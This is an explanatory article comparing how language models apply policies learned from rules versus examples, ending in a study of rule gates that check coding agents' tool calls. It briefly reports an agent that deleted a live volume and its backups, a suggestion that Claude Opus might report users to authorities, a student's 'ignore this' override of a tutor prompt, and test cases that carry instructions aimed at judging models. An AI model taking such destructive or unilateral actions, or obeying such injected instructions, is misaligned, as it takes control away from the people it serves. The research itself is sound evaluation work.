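# How language models generalize from policy examples and from stated rules

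## Rules, examples and the ways a model receives them

A policy states which inputs or actions should get which decision. Online marketplaces write policies about what sellers may list, and political scientists write them about which news reports count as describing a protest. Until recently only people applied these policies, but language models now do much of that work. Language models are programs that learn to predict text from very large collections of it and can then answer questions, sort documents and carry out instructions. The companies that build the models also write policies about the models' own conduct, such as what to refuse or when to check with a user before deleting files.

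A policy can be given as a general rule or as a set of decided cases. People mostly move between the two without noticing, as when a new moderator reads the guidelines and some past decisions before starting work. The form matters more for a language model, because a rule and a set of cases that seem to express the same policy can lead it to different decisions on the next input.

### Four ways to convey a policy

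The quickest way to give a model a rule is to write it into the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. "Block listings for weapons" is rule text, a general statement that does not decide any individual case. A developer can also put worked examples in the prompt, each a concrete input shown with the decision it should get and sometimes the reason. Either way, the model adapts only for that prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds, do not change.

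Training changes the model's weights, and here too a developer can either state a rule or show examples of its application. To state the rule, the developer trains the model on documents that describe it, such as the policy itself, articles about it, or questions and answers that explain it. These documents need not contain any decisions, and the developer hopes that a model that has learned the description will act on it. To show how the rule applies, the developer trains the model on worked examples, called demonstrations, until it reproduces the decisions in them. Training an existing model further on a chosen dataset of either kind is called fine-tuning.

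Developers freely combine rules and examples, both in prompts and in training. Anyone can edit a prompt in a minute, but changing a trained-in policy takes another round of training.

### What the examples leave open

Suppose a marketplace allows listings for a kitchen knife and a pair of kitchen scissors but blocks a hunting knife and a pocket knife. At least two rules are consistent with these four decisions.

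| Listing | Marketplace's decision | "Block blades made to be carried" | "Allow only kitchen blades" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen knife | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Kitchen scissors | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Hunting knife | Block | Block | Block |
| Pocket knife | Block | Block | Block |
| Garden shears | None yet | Allow | Block |

The four decisions are clear, but they don't settle whether garden shears are allowed. The rule about carrying allows them because they live in a shed, while the kitchen rule blocks them because nobody cooks with them. This is what it means for examples to underdetermine a rule. The marketplace could eliminate the kitchen rule by adding the shears as a fifth example, marked as allowed. But "block every knife except kitchen knives" would still fit all five decisions, and it would block a woodcarving knife that never leaves the workbench, which the rule about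 carrying allows. Each new example eliminates some of the possible rules, but others always remain.

In an example from *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025), ChatGPT was given "Cat → 10, Fish → 25" and asked for Bird. It answered that infinitely many rules fit. Given two more pairs, Deer → 17 and Dog → 13, it gave a single rule (multiply the number of letters by the alphabet position of the first letter, then add one) and the answer 9. Cat and Fish alone also fit "fifteen times the number of letters, minus 35", which would make Bird 25. Deer doesn't fit this second rule, because it has as many letters as Fish but is paired with a different number. This was one exchange, and another run might go differently. Models often answer without pointing out the ambiguity, and their answer depends on which rule they favor.

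Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) measured that lean in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. They gave two versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, sixteen examples that fitted two rules equally well. In one set-up, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could mean either sentiment or topic. They then tested the models on texts for which the two rules give different labels, such as praise for a restaurant. Both versions mostly sorted by sentiment.

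The paper also tests ways to steer the models toward the less natural feature. Across the tasks, the version with extra training in following instructions chose that feature only 30.5% of the time. A written instruction naming the feature added 24 points, examples that ruled out the rival feature added 21, and a stock reason attached to each example added 34. Stating the intended rule alongside sixteen examples that fit it therefore brought the model only a little past an even split. The instruction did not help the older version without that training. These are old models, so the percentages should not be applied to current ones, but the design shows well how much a model's default preference can affect its choice when the examples fit more than one rule.

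The choice of examples therefore matters more than their number. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) compares examples from a pool that fits several rules with examples from a pool that fits only one, using two, four or eight examples on two tasks. With the same number of examples, those from the second pool gave higher accuracy, and the gap generally widened as the number grew.

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, give a theory that explains why. They treat an ideal model as weighing candidate tasks t, much as a detective weighs suspects. Leaving aside a factor for the new input, the weight on each candidate after reading a prompt is proportional to

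π(t) × p(i | t) × p(x₁, y₁ | t) × … × p(x_N, y_N | t)

Here π(t) is the weight the task had from training, i is the instruction, and each pair (x, y) is an input with its decision. In the marketplace example, the four original listings multiply the weights of the carrying rule and the kitchen rule by the same amount (if the listings themselves are equally likely under both), so the ratio between the weights stays the same. The shears example reduces the kitchen rule's weight to zero, or close to zero for a reader who allows for mistakes in the examples. Tong and colleagues prove that the ideal model's error shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, at a rate set by the rival task that is hardest to distinguish from the intended one. Their proof assumes that the examples distinguish every pair of tasks, but forty more listings for kitchen knives and pocket knives would not distinguish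 these two rules. Real models also differ from the ideal one, and the theory adds a separate error term for that difference.

Moving the examples from the prompt into training does not close the gap. OpenAI publishes a long policy for its models, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists reasons why the company's models still depart from that policy. One is that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave in unintended ways in new situations.

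### What the rule text leaves open

If the model gets only the rule "block weapons", without the examples, it will very likely block the hunting knife. Whether it will block the pocket knife is hard to predict, since people have hurt each other with pocket knives but also use them to open parcels. "Weapon" is an open term, which means that applying it to a particular case takes further judgement. Defining a weapon as "an object made to injure" is of limited help, because the seller may dispute what the pocket knife was made for.

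OpenAI concedes the same about its own rules, writing that "Be honest" is a good value but "not a complete decision procedure". This is one reason OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) prints sample answers beside many of its rules, typically one that complies and one that violates the rule. In one example, a developer has told the model to act as a maths tutor and give hints, never the solution, and a student orders it to ignore this and solve the problem step by step. The compliant answer offers to work through the problem together and asks the student how to turn it into an equation, while the violating answer starts solving it. In another, a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real. The compliant answer hedges kindly and the violating answer is a flat no. A note explains that a parent may be listening with a child.

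The tooth fairy example shows the limits of both rules and examples. A reader who knew only the rule "be honest" might well have simply said no, so the example supplies guidance that the rule lacks. The permission to hedge surely extends to Father Christmas and probably doesn't extend to a question about horoscopes, but nothing in the example itself sets that limit.

OpenAI says it keeps these examples few and chooses hard prompts near a decision boundary, and it compares the arrangement to a written constitution with case law around it. It also hopes that specific guidance will reduce variation across similar prompts, which seems reasonable, but the post reports no test of rules with examples against rules alone. OpenAI also keeps changing the text, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an update to the Model Spec on 18 August 2026.

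### Accuracy, adherence and consistency

A model applying a policy can fail on accuracy, adherence or consistency, and each needs its own measure. Accuracy is the share of decisions that match a reference, usually labels from human reviewers. Adherence is deciding as the supplied policy requires, even when the model's habits or a label's usual meaning would lead to a different decision. Consistency is making the same decision on inputs that differ only in ways the policy treats as irrelevant.

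A model that blocks every listing is perfectly consistent but useless. Two models can each get 90% of listings right while one wrongly blocks every letter opener and the other blocks or allows the same pocket knife depending on whether the title mentions Father's Day. Only the second is inconsistent, which can be measured by showing it matched pairs of listings and counting how often its decision flips.

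Adherence to a policy can be hard to judge from accuracy scores. Suppose a marketplace for campers has an unusual policy that allows pocket knives and blocks kitchen scissors. A model that relies on the usual meaning of "prohibited item" will get both wrong under the policy. But if the reviewers who made the reference labels also relied on that usual meaning, the model will get a perfect accuracy score without having used the policy.

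Ordinary tests miss this because they rarely contain such a policy. For the hunting knife, the rule text, the label "weapon" and the examples all support the same decision, so a model could answer correctly by using any of them or by copying the most similar example. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, make the same argument about codebooks, the written definitions social scientists use to sort texts into categories. They found that fine-tuning on labelled decisions raised accuracy but did not reliably make models follow the definitions they were given. To measure whether a model follows the rule text, a tester needs cases where the rule text, label and examples support different decisions.

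*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested sixteen models against the published behaviour policies of OpenAI, Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) and Google, using prompts written to probe those policies and other models as judges. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet met Anthropic's principles 84% of the time, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash met Google's 64% of the time. But Claude models also scored well on OpenAI's policy. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to overlap between that policy and the principles Anthropic trains on, which seems right. A high score on such a test therefore means that a model behaves as the policy asks, but not necessarily because of the policy.

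Comparisons of rules with examples can also mislead because examples often contain boundaries the rule text omits. The earlier rule, "block blades made to be carried", would block travel nail scissors, but an added example might show that the marketplace allows them. An example that the rule seems to cover but that falls outside it is a counterexample. A tester who gives one model the rule and another the rule plus the nail scissors example will find that the second does better on small scissors. The tester may conclude that models learn better from examples, when the second model was given more of the policy. A fair test writes the exemption into the rule text as well, so that the two prompts differ only in form.

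### Early findings on prompting with examples

Early research on examples in prompts used models that are now several generations old, but it set the questions for later work. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 and made prompting with examples a standard method. It distinguished zero-shot prompts, which contain only an instruction, from one-shot prompts with a single example and few-shot prompts with typically 10 to 100. Fine-tuning at the time usually took thousands of examples or more. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with zero-shot prompts, 68.0% with one-shot and 71.2% with few-shot. Larger models benefited more from the examples.

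In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) reported results suggesting that language models learn little from the labels in their examples. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones, performance across twelve models usually fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. They concluded that examples help mostly by showing the set of possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format. The models could already tell a positive review from a negative one. Some drops were larger, and one model lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial news sentences.

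Random labels, however, give a model no rival rule to follow, so it can do little better than fall back on habit. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran a sharper test by flipping every label, so that positive reviews in the prompt were labeled "negative". They still graded answers against the ordinary labels, so a low score suggests that the model followed the examples. The score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%, while those of small models hardly changed. Instruction tuning, the extra training that makes models follow requests, strengthened the habit. Google's PaLM models scored as low as 31%, but their instruction-tuned versions never followed the flipped labels more often than chance.

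In later terminology, this was an adherence test, and small models still do badly on it. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, eight examples with flipped labels on two collections of film reviews. Its answers agreed with the examples 52.6% and 51.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. The examples had disrupted the model's usual labeling without getting it to follow the new rule. Eight examples is a small number, though, and Wei and colleagues had used sixteen for each label.

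Model size only partly explains whether a model follows flipped labels. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, ran the flipped-label test on snapshots taken throughout the initial training of OLMo3, an open model whose developers release its intermediate states. The larger versions followed the flipped examples more often, but they kept switching between the examples and the memorized meaning of the labels. In a related test, the answers to the sums in the prompt happened to run 1, 2, 3. The largest version solved the next sum 81% of the time at one point in training, 0% a little later, when it continued the sequence instead, and 81.7% soon after that. Accuracy on ordinary tasks with correct labels stayed steady throughout.

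## One rule read by several models: measuring whether similar inputs get the same decision

Finished models from different companies can interpret the same rule differently, as OLMo3 did at different points in its training. This matters when models help train other models. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges which of two answers better follows a written principle, and training then pushes the final model toward the preferred answers. If the choice of judge changes which answers are preferred, it also changes how the final model behaves.

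*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' verdicts differ when they apply the same rule. The researchers turned 56 principles from Anthropic's published constitution into requirements, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity". Their test cases came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Five open models (two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, two of Google's Gemma and one of Meta's Llama) then judged, yes or no, whether ChatGPT's reply complied with a principle.

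For each conversation, the team measured disagreement as entropy:

D = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of judges who gave answer y. If all five agree, D is 0. A split of four to one gives 0.72, and three to two gives 0.97. The maximum is 1, for an even split.

For 20 of the 56 principles, at least one model dissented on more than half the conversations. This is a strict measure, since one dissenting model is enough to break the consensus. Still, two principles split the panel more than 85% of the time. One requires the reply to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", and the other requires it to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit. A likely reason is that most conversations have nothing to do with either. One model can pass a pancake recipe because nothing in it opposes equality, while another can fail it because it never mentions equality. He and colleagues point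 out that Constitutional AI has no step for checking whether a principle applies at all.

They also told the models to read each principle broadly, by its purpose, or narrowly, by its literal wording. Where the two instructions led to opposite verdicts, the answers all five models gave without either instruction matched the broad reading more often, though for a few principles they matched the narrow reading more often. In their plain-language summary, *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, Nadeem, He and colleagues suggest this could explain why Claude Opus might try to report a user's serious wrongdoing to the authorities. One of Anthropic's principles favors the response that is "less risky for humanity in the long run", and a broad reader could take that as a reason to act. In the research paper, they concede that such a causal link is hard to establish.

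### Narrowing the spread

Courts have long dealt with vague rules, and He and colleagues borrowed two of their remedies. One is to tell the models how to interpret the rules. The team wrote twelve interpretive strategies, based mostly on *Reading Law*, a handbook of legal interpretation by the US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner, and tested them on the five principles with the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations. On all five, entropy was highest or nearly highest when the panel had no strategy, but no strategy worked for every principle. Most of the twelve helped with a principle about not making assumptions about the user, while only one did more good than harm for the principle about humanity's benefit.

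The other remedy is to rewrite the rule. For this, the team replaced the panel with a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, which read each rule under all twelve strategies. They used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model to propose wordings that stayed close to the original text and on which the twelve readings agreed. "Minimize overall threats to humanity" became "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", and its entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033. Entropy for the other four rules started between 0.265 and 0.345 and ended between 0.016 and 0.096.

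These large drops show only that one model's verdicts became less sensitive to reading instructions. Five different models might still disagree about the new wording. The two measures can differ widely. For example, the equality principle split the five-model panel more than almost any other, yet it was the most stable of the 56 when one model read it in twelve ways.

A rewrite can also lower entropy by changing what the rule requires. The original rule on torture required the model to "discourage and oppose" it, and the revised one requires only that the response not promote or condone it. The pancake recipe clearly passes the revised rule and arguably fails the original. Seven people checked the rewrites for changes of meaning, and most of them accepted the versions reported above. They were less happy with a simpler method that only prompted a model for revisions. It replaced "minimize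 long-term risks for humanity" with a requirement that every response include a song or rhyme promoting safe behavior, which is easier for judges to agree on.

### Building pairs and counting flips

For a marketplace that runs a single model, the narrower question is whether that model gives two similar listings the same decision. The marketplace can test this with matched pairs of paraphrases, which state the same facts in different words, or near-duplicates, which differ in a fact the policy ignores, such as the color of a knife's handle.

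It is hard to make sure that the policy ignores a change in wording. A rule against blades made to be carried may allow "folding knife, handy for opening parcels" but prohibit "folding knife, handy to have on you", though the listings look alike. Reviewers should therefore ask whether the policy decides both the same way, which is stricter than asking whether they mean roughly the same thing. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) took unusual care over this in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*. Their rewordings had to keep every name, date and amount and add no hint of urgency or permission. Two models from different companies then checked each rewording, and a person read it.

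The set also needs pairs that differ in a feature the policy does turn on, to catch a model that blocks everything. (Keeping the input and reversing the policy is a different test, of adherence.)

The flip rate is the share of matched pairs on which the decision changes. Its complement, raw agreement, can look high simply because violations are rare. Suppose a model judges 100 posts twice and flags three each time, but only one post is flagged in both runs. The runs agree on 96% of posts, yet they disagree on four of the five posts that either run flagged. Statisticians correct for agreement by chance with the formula

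(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

but they estimate chance in different ways. Cohen's kappa gives 0.31 here and Gwet's AC1 gives 0.96, so a tester should also report the four out of five.

### Wording or luck

Models often answer the same prompt differently on different runs because they normally pick each word partly at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes a model pick the most likely word every time, but that doesn't always remove the variation. Demirkiran and Ernstberger measured the remaining variation in guards, which are models that approve or block each action an AI agent is about to take. As a placebo, they changed only the spaces in the user's request, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its verdicts. When they reworded the request in six different ways, each rewording changed between 12.4% and 14.9% of the verdicts. Without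 the placebo, a tester would have attributed nearly all of those changes to the wording.

Suppose a model blocks a post with probability p in one wording and q in another. Two runs, one per wording, will differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which is the flip rate. Two runs on the same wording will differ with probability 2p(1 − p) for the first wording or 2q(1 − q) for the second. Subtracting the average of these two noise rates from the flip rate leaves exactly (p − q)². If p is 0.9 and q is 0.6, the flip rate is 42%, the average noise is 33%, and the wording accounts for the remaining 9 points. Because a 30-point change in the chance of blocking adds only 9 points of flips, it also helps to run each wording several times and compare the blocking rates directly.

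### A worked example

Suppose two models each judge ten posts in two wordings, and the right decision for each post, allow or block, is the same for both wordings. Model A is right on 16 of its 20 judgments and gives different decisions for the two wordings of four posts. Model B is right on 12 of 20 and always gives both wordings the same decision.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts right in both wordings | 6 | 6 |
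| Posts right in one wording only | 4 | 0 |
| Posts wrong in both wordings | 0 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Flip rate | 40% | 0% |

The less accurate model is more consistent. With only two possible decisions, every flip contains exactly one mistake, so all four of Model A's mistakes come from its flips. A model's accuracy minus half its flip rate gives the share of posts it gets right in both wordings, which is 60% for both models.

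Which model is better depends on the use. If Model A wrongly allows a post in one of its two wordings, a rule-breaker can keep rewording until the post gets through. Model B decides the same four posts wrongly every time, but that consistency makes its mistakes easier to find and perhaps to fix with a clearer rule.

Ten posts are far too few to estimate the flip rate precisely. If four of the ten decisions flip, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, and if none flip, it could still be as high as 31%. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five model families gave the same verdict on 90% to 100% of paraphrase pairs, but the test also used only ten pairs and had a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

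### Recent measurements under rewording

After subtracting the placebo rate, Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that rewording the request in English raised the rate of flipped verdicts by at most 1.4 percentage points for any general-purpose model, and by 1.8 and 3.5 points for two purpose-built guards. These small increases are reassuring, but the action being judged stayed the same, and the request may not matter much to the verdict. The most accurate guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave identical verdicts without the request.

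Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, reworded the text being judged itself and found far more inconsistency. They tested six small open models that screen chatbots' replies for safety, and the models' average flip rates ranged from 28% to 51%. In one example, the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98 for safety, while "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41, low enough to count as unsafe.

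Those averages overstate the problem in two ways. A reply counts as flipped if any one of its paraphrases changes the label, so a model with a 5% chance of flipping on each of ten independent paraphrases would score about 40%. Each average also gives equal weight to the groups of replies that the model first scored as clearly unsafe, doubtful and clearly safe, though every model flipped fewer than 1% of the clearly safe replies. The same small model wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning, so some pairs may not be true paraphrases.

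Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all paraphrases of a reply the same score. Using the average score as the target reduced flips but also lowered accuracy, because the training pushed all scores toward "safe", making the guards a real example of Model B. A more cautious target, which discounts a few unusually high scores, cut flip rates by 45% to 81% and raised accuracy on a separate test for five of the six models.

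Rewording the instructions can matter too. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), the small open model OLMo-2-7B missed 80% of the violations in one set of ethical cases, but 50% after a paraphrase of its instructions. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" had a much bigger effect. The model then missed only 2% of violations but wrongly flagged 73% of the acceptable cases, up from 3%, so the swap changed its decision on at least 70% of them. On the same cases, the paraphrase hardly affected Gemma-2-9B, but the swap made it flag too little instead of too much.

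### Added context

A model's decision on the same input can also change when other text appears beside it. Many chatbots look up documents and paste them into the prompt next to the user's question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects guardrails, models that screen the questions going into a chatbot or the replies coming out. It compared the verdicts of five guardrails on 6,795 harmful questions, with and without five harmless Wikipedia passages attached to each question.

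On average the guardrails changed their verdict on 10.9% of questions and 8.4% of replies. Some of these flips could be noise, because each one compares a verdict with just one other. But pure noise would turn wrong verdicts into right ones as often as the reverse, and 72% of the flips on harmful questions went from right to wrong, compared with 33% on harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. Both results fit the explanation that calm encyclopedia prose pushes a guardrail toward "safe".

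One passage was enough to cause most of the effect, and randomly chosen passages also caused flips. The fixes did not work well. More reasoning lowered gpt-oss-120b's flip rate by only about 0.5 points on questions and 1.5 on replies. Telling the guardrails to ignore the documents reduced flips for several of them, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining flips on questions changed the decision for the worse.

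Other rules in the prompt can have the same kind of effect. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the Princeton group, tested six models as judges of 500 conversations against 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's Model Spec. The models saw each rule alone and then all 57 together, five times over. Depending on the model, verdicts shifted significantly on 65% to 79% of the rules, almost always toward leniency. In one conversation, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old, and the chatbot suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a breach when it saw only the rule against regulated advice, but none when it saw the full list.

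Liao and colleagues also checked whether a model's verdict on a whole list of rules matched its separate verdicts on each rule. Mismatches rose from 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with 57. Part of that rise comes from the number of rules, since one false alarm among 57 separate verdicts is enough to cause a mismatch. This effect doesn't influence the shift toward leniency on individual rules. Requiring the models to check the rules one by one reduced mismatches for three of them and increased them for two.

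### Rule text with and without examples

Few studies compare rule text with examples for consistency, and none seems to have directly tested how often decisions change under rewording. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*. They had models label posts from the social network Bluesky using either its full written policy or brief label definitions with ten past decisions per label. The two prompts worked about equally well for the best model. Another model, Gemma 4, gave the same label under both prompts on 82.4% of posts that Bluesky had already moderated.

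Agreement between models was also similar, with an AC1 of 0.78 between Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 under the full policy and 0.82 between Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 with examples. Because the model pairs differ, the gap is weak evidence about the effect of examples. The two prompts also differed in content. The examples were Bluesky's own decisions, and Majumdar and colleagues judged only 83.7% of a sample of posts that Bluesky had labeled to be violations. Some examples therefore probably conveyed a stricter policy than the one the researchers used for grading. That may be why the human reviewers agreed with the decision made under the written policy on 22 of the 27 posts that Gemma 4 flagged only when given examples.

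Ten models wrongly flagged an average of 13.6% of ordinary posts when the prompt contained ten typical cases per label. When it contained the ten past cases most similar to each post, they wrongly flagged 28.7%, often as "rude". Choosing examples by similarity could also make a model less consistent, because rewording a post may change which examples appear in the prompt.

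## Rules for coding agents: definitions alone against definitions with examples

Majumdar and colleagues' comparison on Bluesky posts couldn't show whether examples help because they are examples or because they add to the policy. A study of coding agents comes closer to answering this. A coding agent is a language model that writes software by issuing commands on a developer's computer, such as commands to edit a file, run a test or delete a folder. Each command is called a tool call.

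Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested ways of writing rules for software that checks a coding agent's tool calls before they run. Most calls are harmless, but Beno cites a report of an agent destroying a live storage volume and all its backups in nine seconds. Beno's company, Agent Approve, makes a policy engine to prevent such actions. The user switches on a set of rules, each pairing a kind of action, such as permanently deleting data, with a decision to allow it, block it or ask the user first. A model estimates whether a proposed call matches each rule, and ordinary code turns the matches into a decision.

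### What a decision model does

Most of the models Beno tested are decision models, a type that came to market in September 2026 with Jev, from the company TypeSafe. The company's announcement, *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), presents Jev as a component that software can call for fast, structured decisions. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more neutral definition. A decision model takes material to judge and a question with a fixed set of possible answers, and it returns a probability for each answer in a single call, without generating text. The question can be yes-or-no, a choice among up to 255 options, or a score on a scale of two to ten levels.

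A chatbot answers the same question word by word, and software then has to interpret the reply. A decision model's answer is always in a valid format, but it can still be wrong.

In Beno's tests, each request contained a tool call, a few details such as the working directory, and 27 yes-or-no questions, one per rule. A rule counted as matched when the model gave it a probability of at least 0.5, a threshold Beno fixed in advance. Because the rules arrive with each request, a user can add one without retraining the model. Beno tested 22 decision models from 15 vendors and, for comparison, two general models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash-Lite, with instructions to return a probability for each rule. One decision model went out of service partway through, leaving 23 models for the main comparison.

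### The cases, the labels and the sealed holdout

Agent Approve's customers keep their tool calls private, so Beno built a set of 2,643 synthetic ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 wrote them in 106 families, each based on one scenario, such as cleaning up a repository or messaging a colleague. The families mix hazardous calls with harmless look-alikes, such as a dry run that only prints what it would delete, or a note that quotes a deletion command. Some calls don't contain enough evidence to decide, and others contain instructions aimed at the judging model.

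Each call has a label for 28 of the company's 67 rule templates. The main results concern 23 of these, which call for blocking an action or asking about it if any part of it is hazardous. GPT-6 labeled the calls first, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then labeled them all again, following a written rulebook and without seeing GPT-6's labels. The two agreed on 99.9% of labels, and models settled the disagreements under the same rulebook. Most rules obviously don't apply to most calls, which makes high agreement easier to reach. The two models agreed on every label for 96.6% of the calls.

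Beno put 62 families into a development set and held out the other 44, which contain 1,108 calls, for testing. Splitting by whole families keeps near-copies of a test case out of the development set. Before running any model, Beno recorded a hash of the holdout file, a value that changes if anyone edits the file. This guards against rewriting cases or labels after seeing the scores, but not against repeated testing on the same cases, which Beno went on to do.

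### What the examples added

The basic rule text was a name and a one-sentence definition. One rule covers any action that discards uncommitted changes "with a hard reset, checkout, restore, clean or stash drop", which are operations in git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code. The definition covers only checkouts that discard changes, but doesn't say which ones do. An everyday checkout, which switches to another branch of a project, doesn't discard changes, because git blocks an ordinary switch that would overwrite modified files. A model that reacts to the word "checkout" could still flag it. The longer rule text lists this switch as a counterexample, along with dry runs and the gentler forms of reset.

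Someone with only the definition of permanent deletion might not flag `rm -rf node_modules`, because the developer can easily download the deleted packages again. Under the longer text, any use of `rm -rf` is a permanent deletion, "whatever the target".

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 each wrote a full set of examples and counterexamples, working separately and using the definitions, the labelers' rulebook and Beno's instructions. Neither saw the test cases, the labels, any results or the other's lists. The definitions stayed the same.

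The older prompts also repeated a block of general instructions in all 27 questions, while the prompts with examples included it once. To remove this difference, Beno reran the definitions-only prompts with the instructions given once, and the figures below use that rerun as the baseline.

### Recall, false alarms and interruptions

Recall is the share of real violations that a model flags. The holdout contains 1,610 violations, and a call that breaks several rules counts once for each. Jev 1.14, released in October 2026, flagged 89.3% of them with definitions alone, missing about 172. When the examples written by Opus were added, it flagged 98.2% and missed about 29.

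The false-positive rate is the share of non-violations that a model wrongly flags. On the holdout's roughly 23,500 pairings of a call with a rule it doesn't break, Jev's rate fell from 2.49% to 0.83%, or from about 585 false alarms to 195. Recall rose too, so Jev had not simply become more likely to flag any call. Lowering the 0.5 threshold would also have raised recall, but it would have added false alarms.

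The gate holds up a developer if even one of the 23 rules gives a false alarm, and neither number measures how often that happens. Beno therefore counted how many of the 252 holdout calls that break none of these rules still set off at least one. For Jev, this unnecessary interruption rate fell from 30.6% (77 calls) to 4.8% (12 calls).

A small error rate per rule adds up quickly. If a model made its false alarms independently at a rate f, the share of harmless calls it interrupted would be

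1 − (1 − f)²³

which is 44% for Jev's rate with definitions and 17% for its rate with examples. The measured shares are lower, probably because false alarms bunch together on the same calls and some fall on calls that break another rule anyway. The two measures can even rank models differently. With examples, Liquid d1-ultra raised fewer than a third as many false alarms as Jev, but it interrupted 15 harmless calls to Jev's 12.

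The Opus examples raised recall on all 23 models, by 5.5 to 26.1 points. The GPT-6 examples raised it by 1.9 to 22.5 points, though two of those gains were within the margin of error. The Opus examples also lowered the false-positive rate on 21 models and the interruption rate on 22. The table shows six models from across the range. All figures are percentages, and the column without names shows a control discussed below.

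| Model | Recall, definitions | Recall, with examples | Recall, examples without names | Interruptions, definitions | Interruptions, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 89.3 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 30.6 | 4.8 |
| SubQ Snap | 90.4 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 17.1 | 6.0 |
| Clef | 74.5 | 96.3 | 93.9 | 11.9 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 69.5 | 92.5 | 92.8 | 11.9 | 16.3 |
| Clef Flash | 54.0 | 80.1 | 70.1 | 12.3 | 11.1 |
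| Celeris-1 | 53.4 | 70.9 | 63.2 | 10.3 | 4.8 |

The examples also brought the models' readings of the rules closer together. The seven models that reached at least 98% recall with the Opus text had ranged from 81.2% to 90.4% with definitions alone, so the highest and lowest must have disagreed on at least 9% of the violations. With examples, they ranged from 98.1% to 98.6%, so no two can have disagreed on more than 4%. He et al. pursued the same goal by rewording vague principles until different readings gave the same verdict. Beno didn't reword the calls, so the study doesn't measure how often rewording would change a single model's verdict.

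### Information or format

The examples might have helped because a listed command resembled the one being judged, so the model could match them by surface similarity. They might also have helped by showing where the policy's boundaries are, in which case stating those boundaries another way should work about as well. Beno ran two controls to separate these explanations.

The first replaced every command, flag, tool, service and path in the Opus lists with a description of the operation, so that `git stash drop` might become "deleting saved work". Beno had predicted that this would shrink the gain. Recall changed by half a point or less on the ten strongest models, while six weaker models lost between 2 and 10 points, Clef Flash the most. Of the other seven, six changed by 1.5 points or less. The seventh, Classify-1, gained nine points, but the share of harmless calls it interrupted rose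 from 29% to 49%.

Strong models apparently know what the commands do. A model that knows `aws s3 rm` deletes stored files doesn't need to see that command in a list, but it may need to be told that the policy covers deleting temporary files. The control left some verbal cues in the text, such as "push" and "reset".

The second control had the same concrete commands, inclusions and exclusions, but in prose instead of lists. Beno tried it on four models. Jev 1.14, SubQ Snap and Perplexity Decider v1.2 stayed within half a point of their recall with lists, and their false-positive rates were the same or lower. Clef Flash's recall fell by 6.4 points.

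The layout and the names affected Clef Flash more, but most of its gain came from the content. The lists raised its recall by 26 points over definitions alone. The gain was about 16 points without the names and about 20 with the lists rewritten as prose. This split is rough because the runs took place on different dates, and two other models' recall changed by 2.5 to 3.8 points when Beno repeated identical requests two weeks apart.

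For the strong models, then, the added information about the policy's boundaries mattered more than the format of the examples. This is more plausible because few entries in the lists are strictly worked examples, which pair one concrete input with its decision. "Dry runs and previews", for instance, is a general exception with some sample commands attached. In practice, Beno compared a short policy with a much fuller one that happened to be laid out as examples.

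The controls also leave two conditions untested. The name-free version kept the list format and the prose version kept the commands, but no version stated the boundaries as general rules without a list or commands. And no model received only past decisions, with no definition.

### Evidence from other tasks

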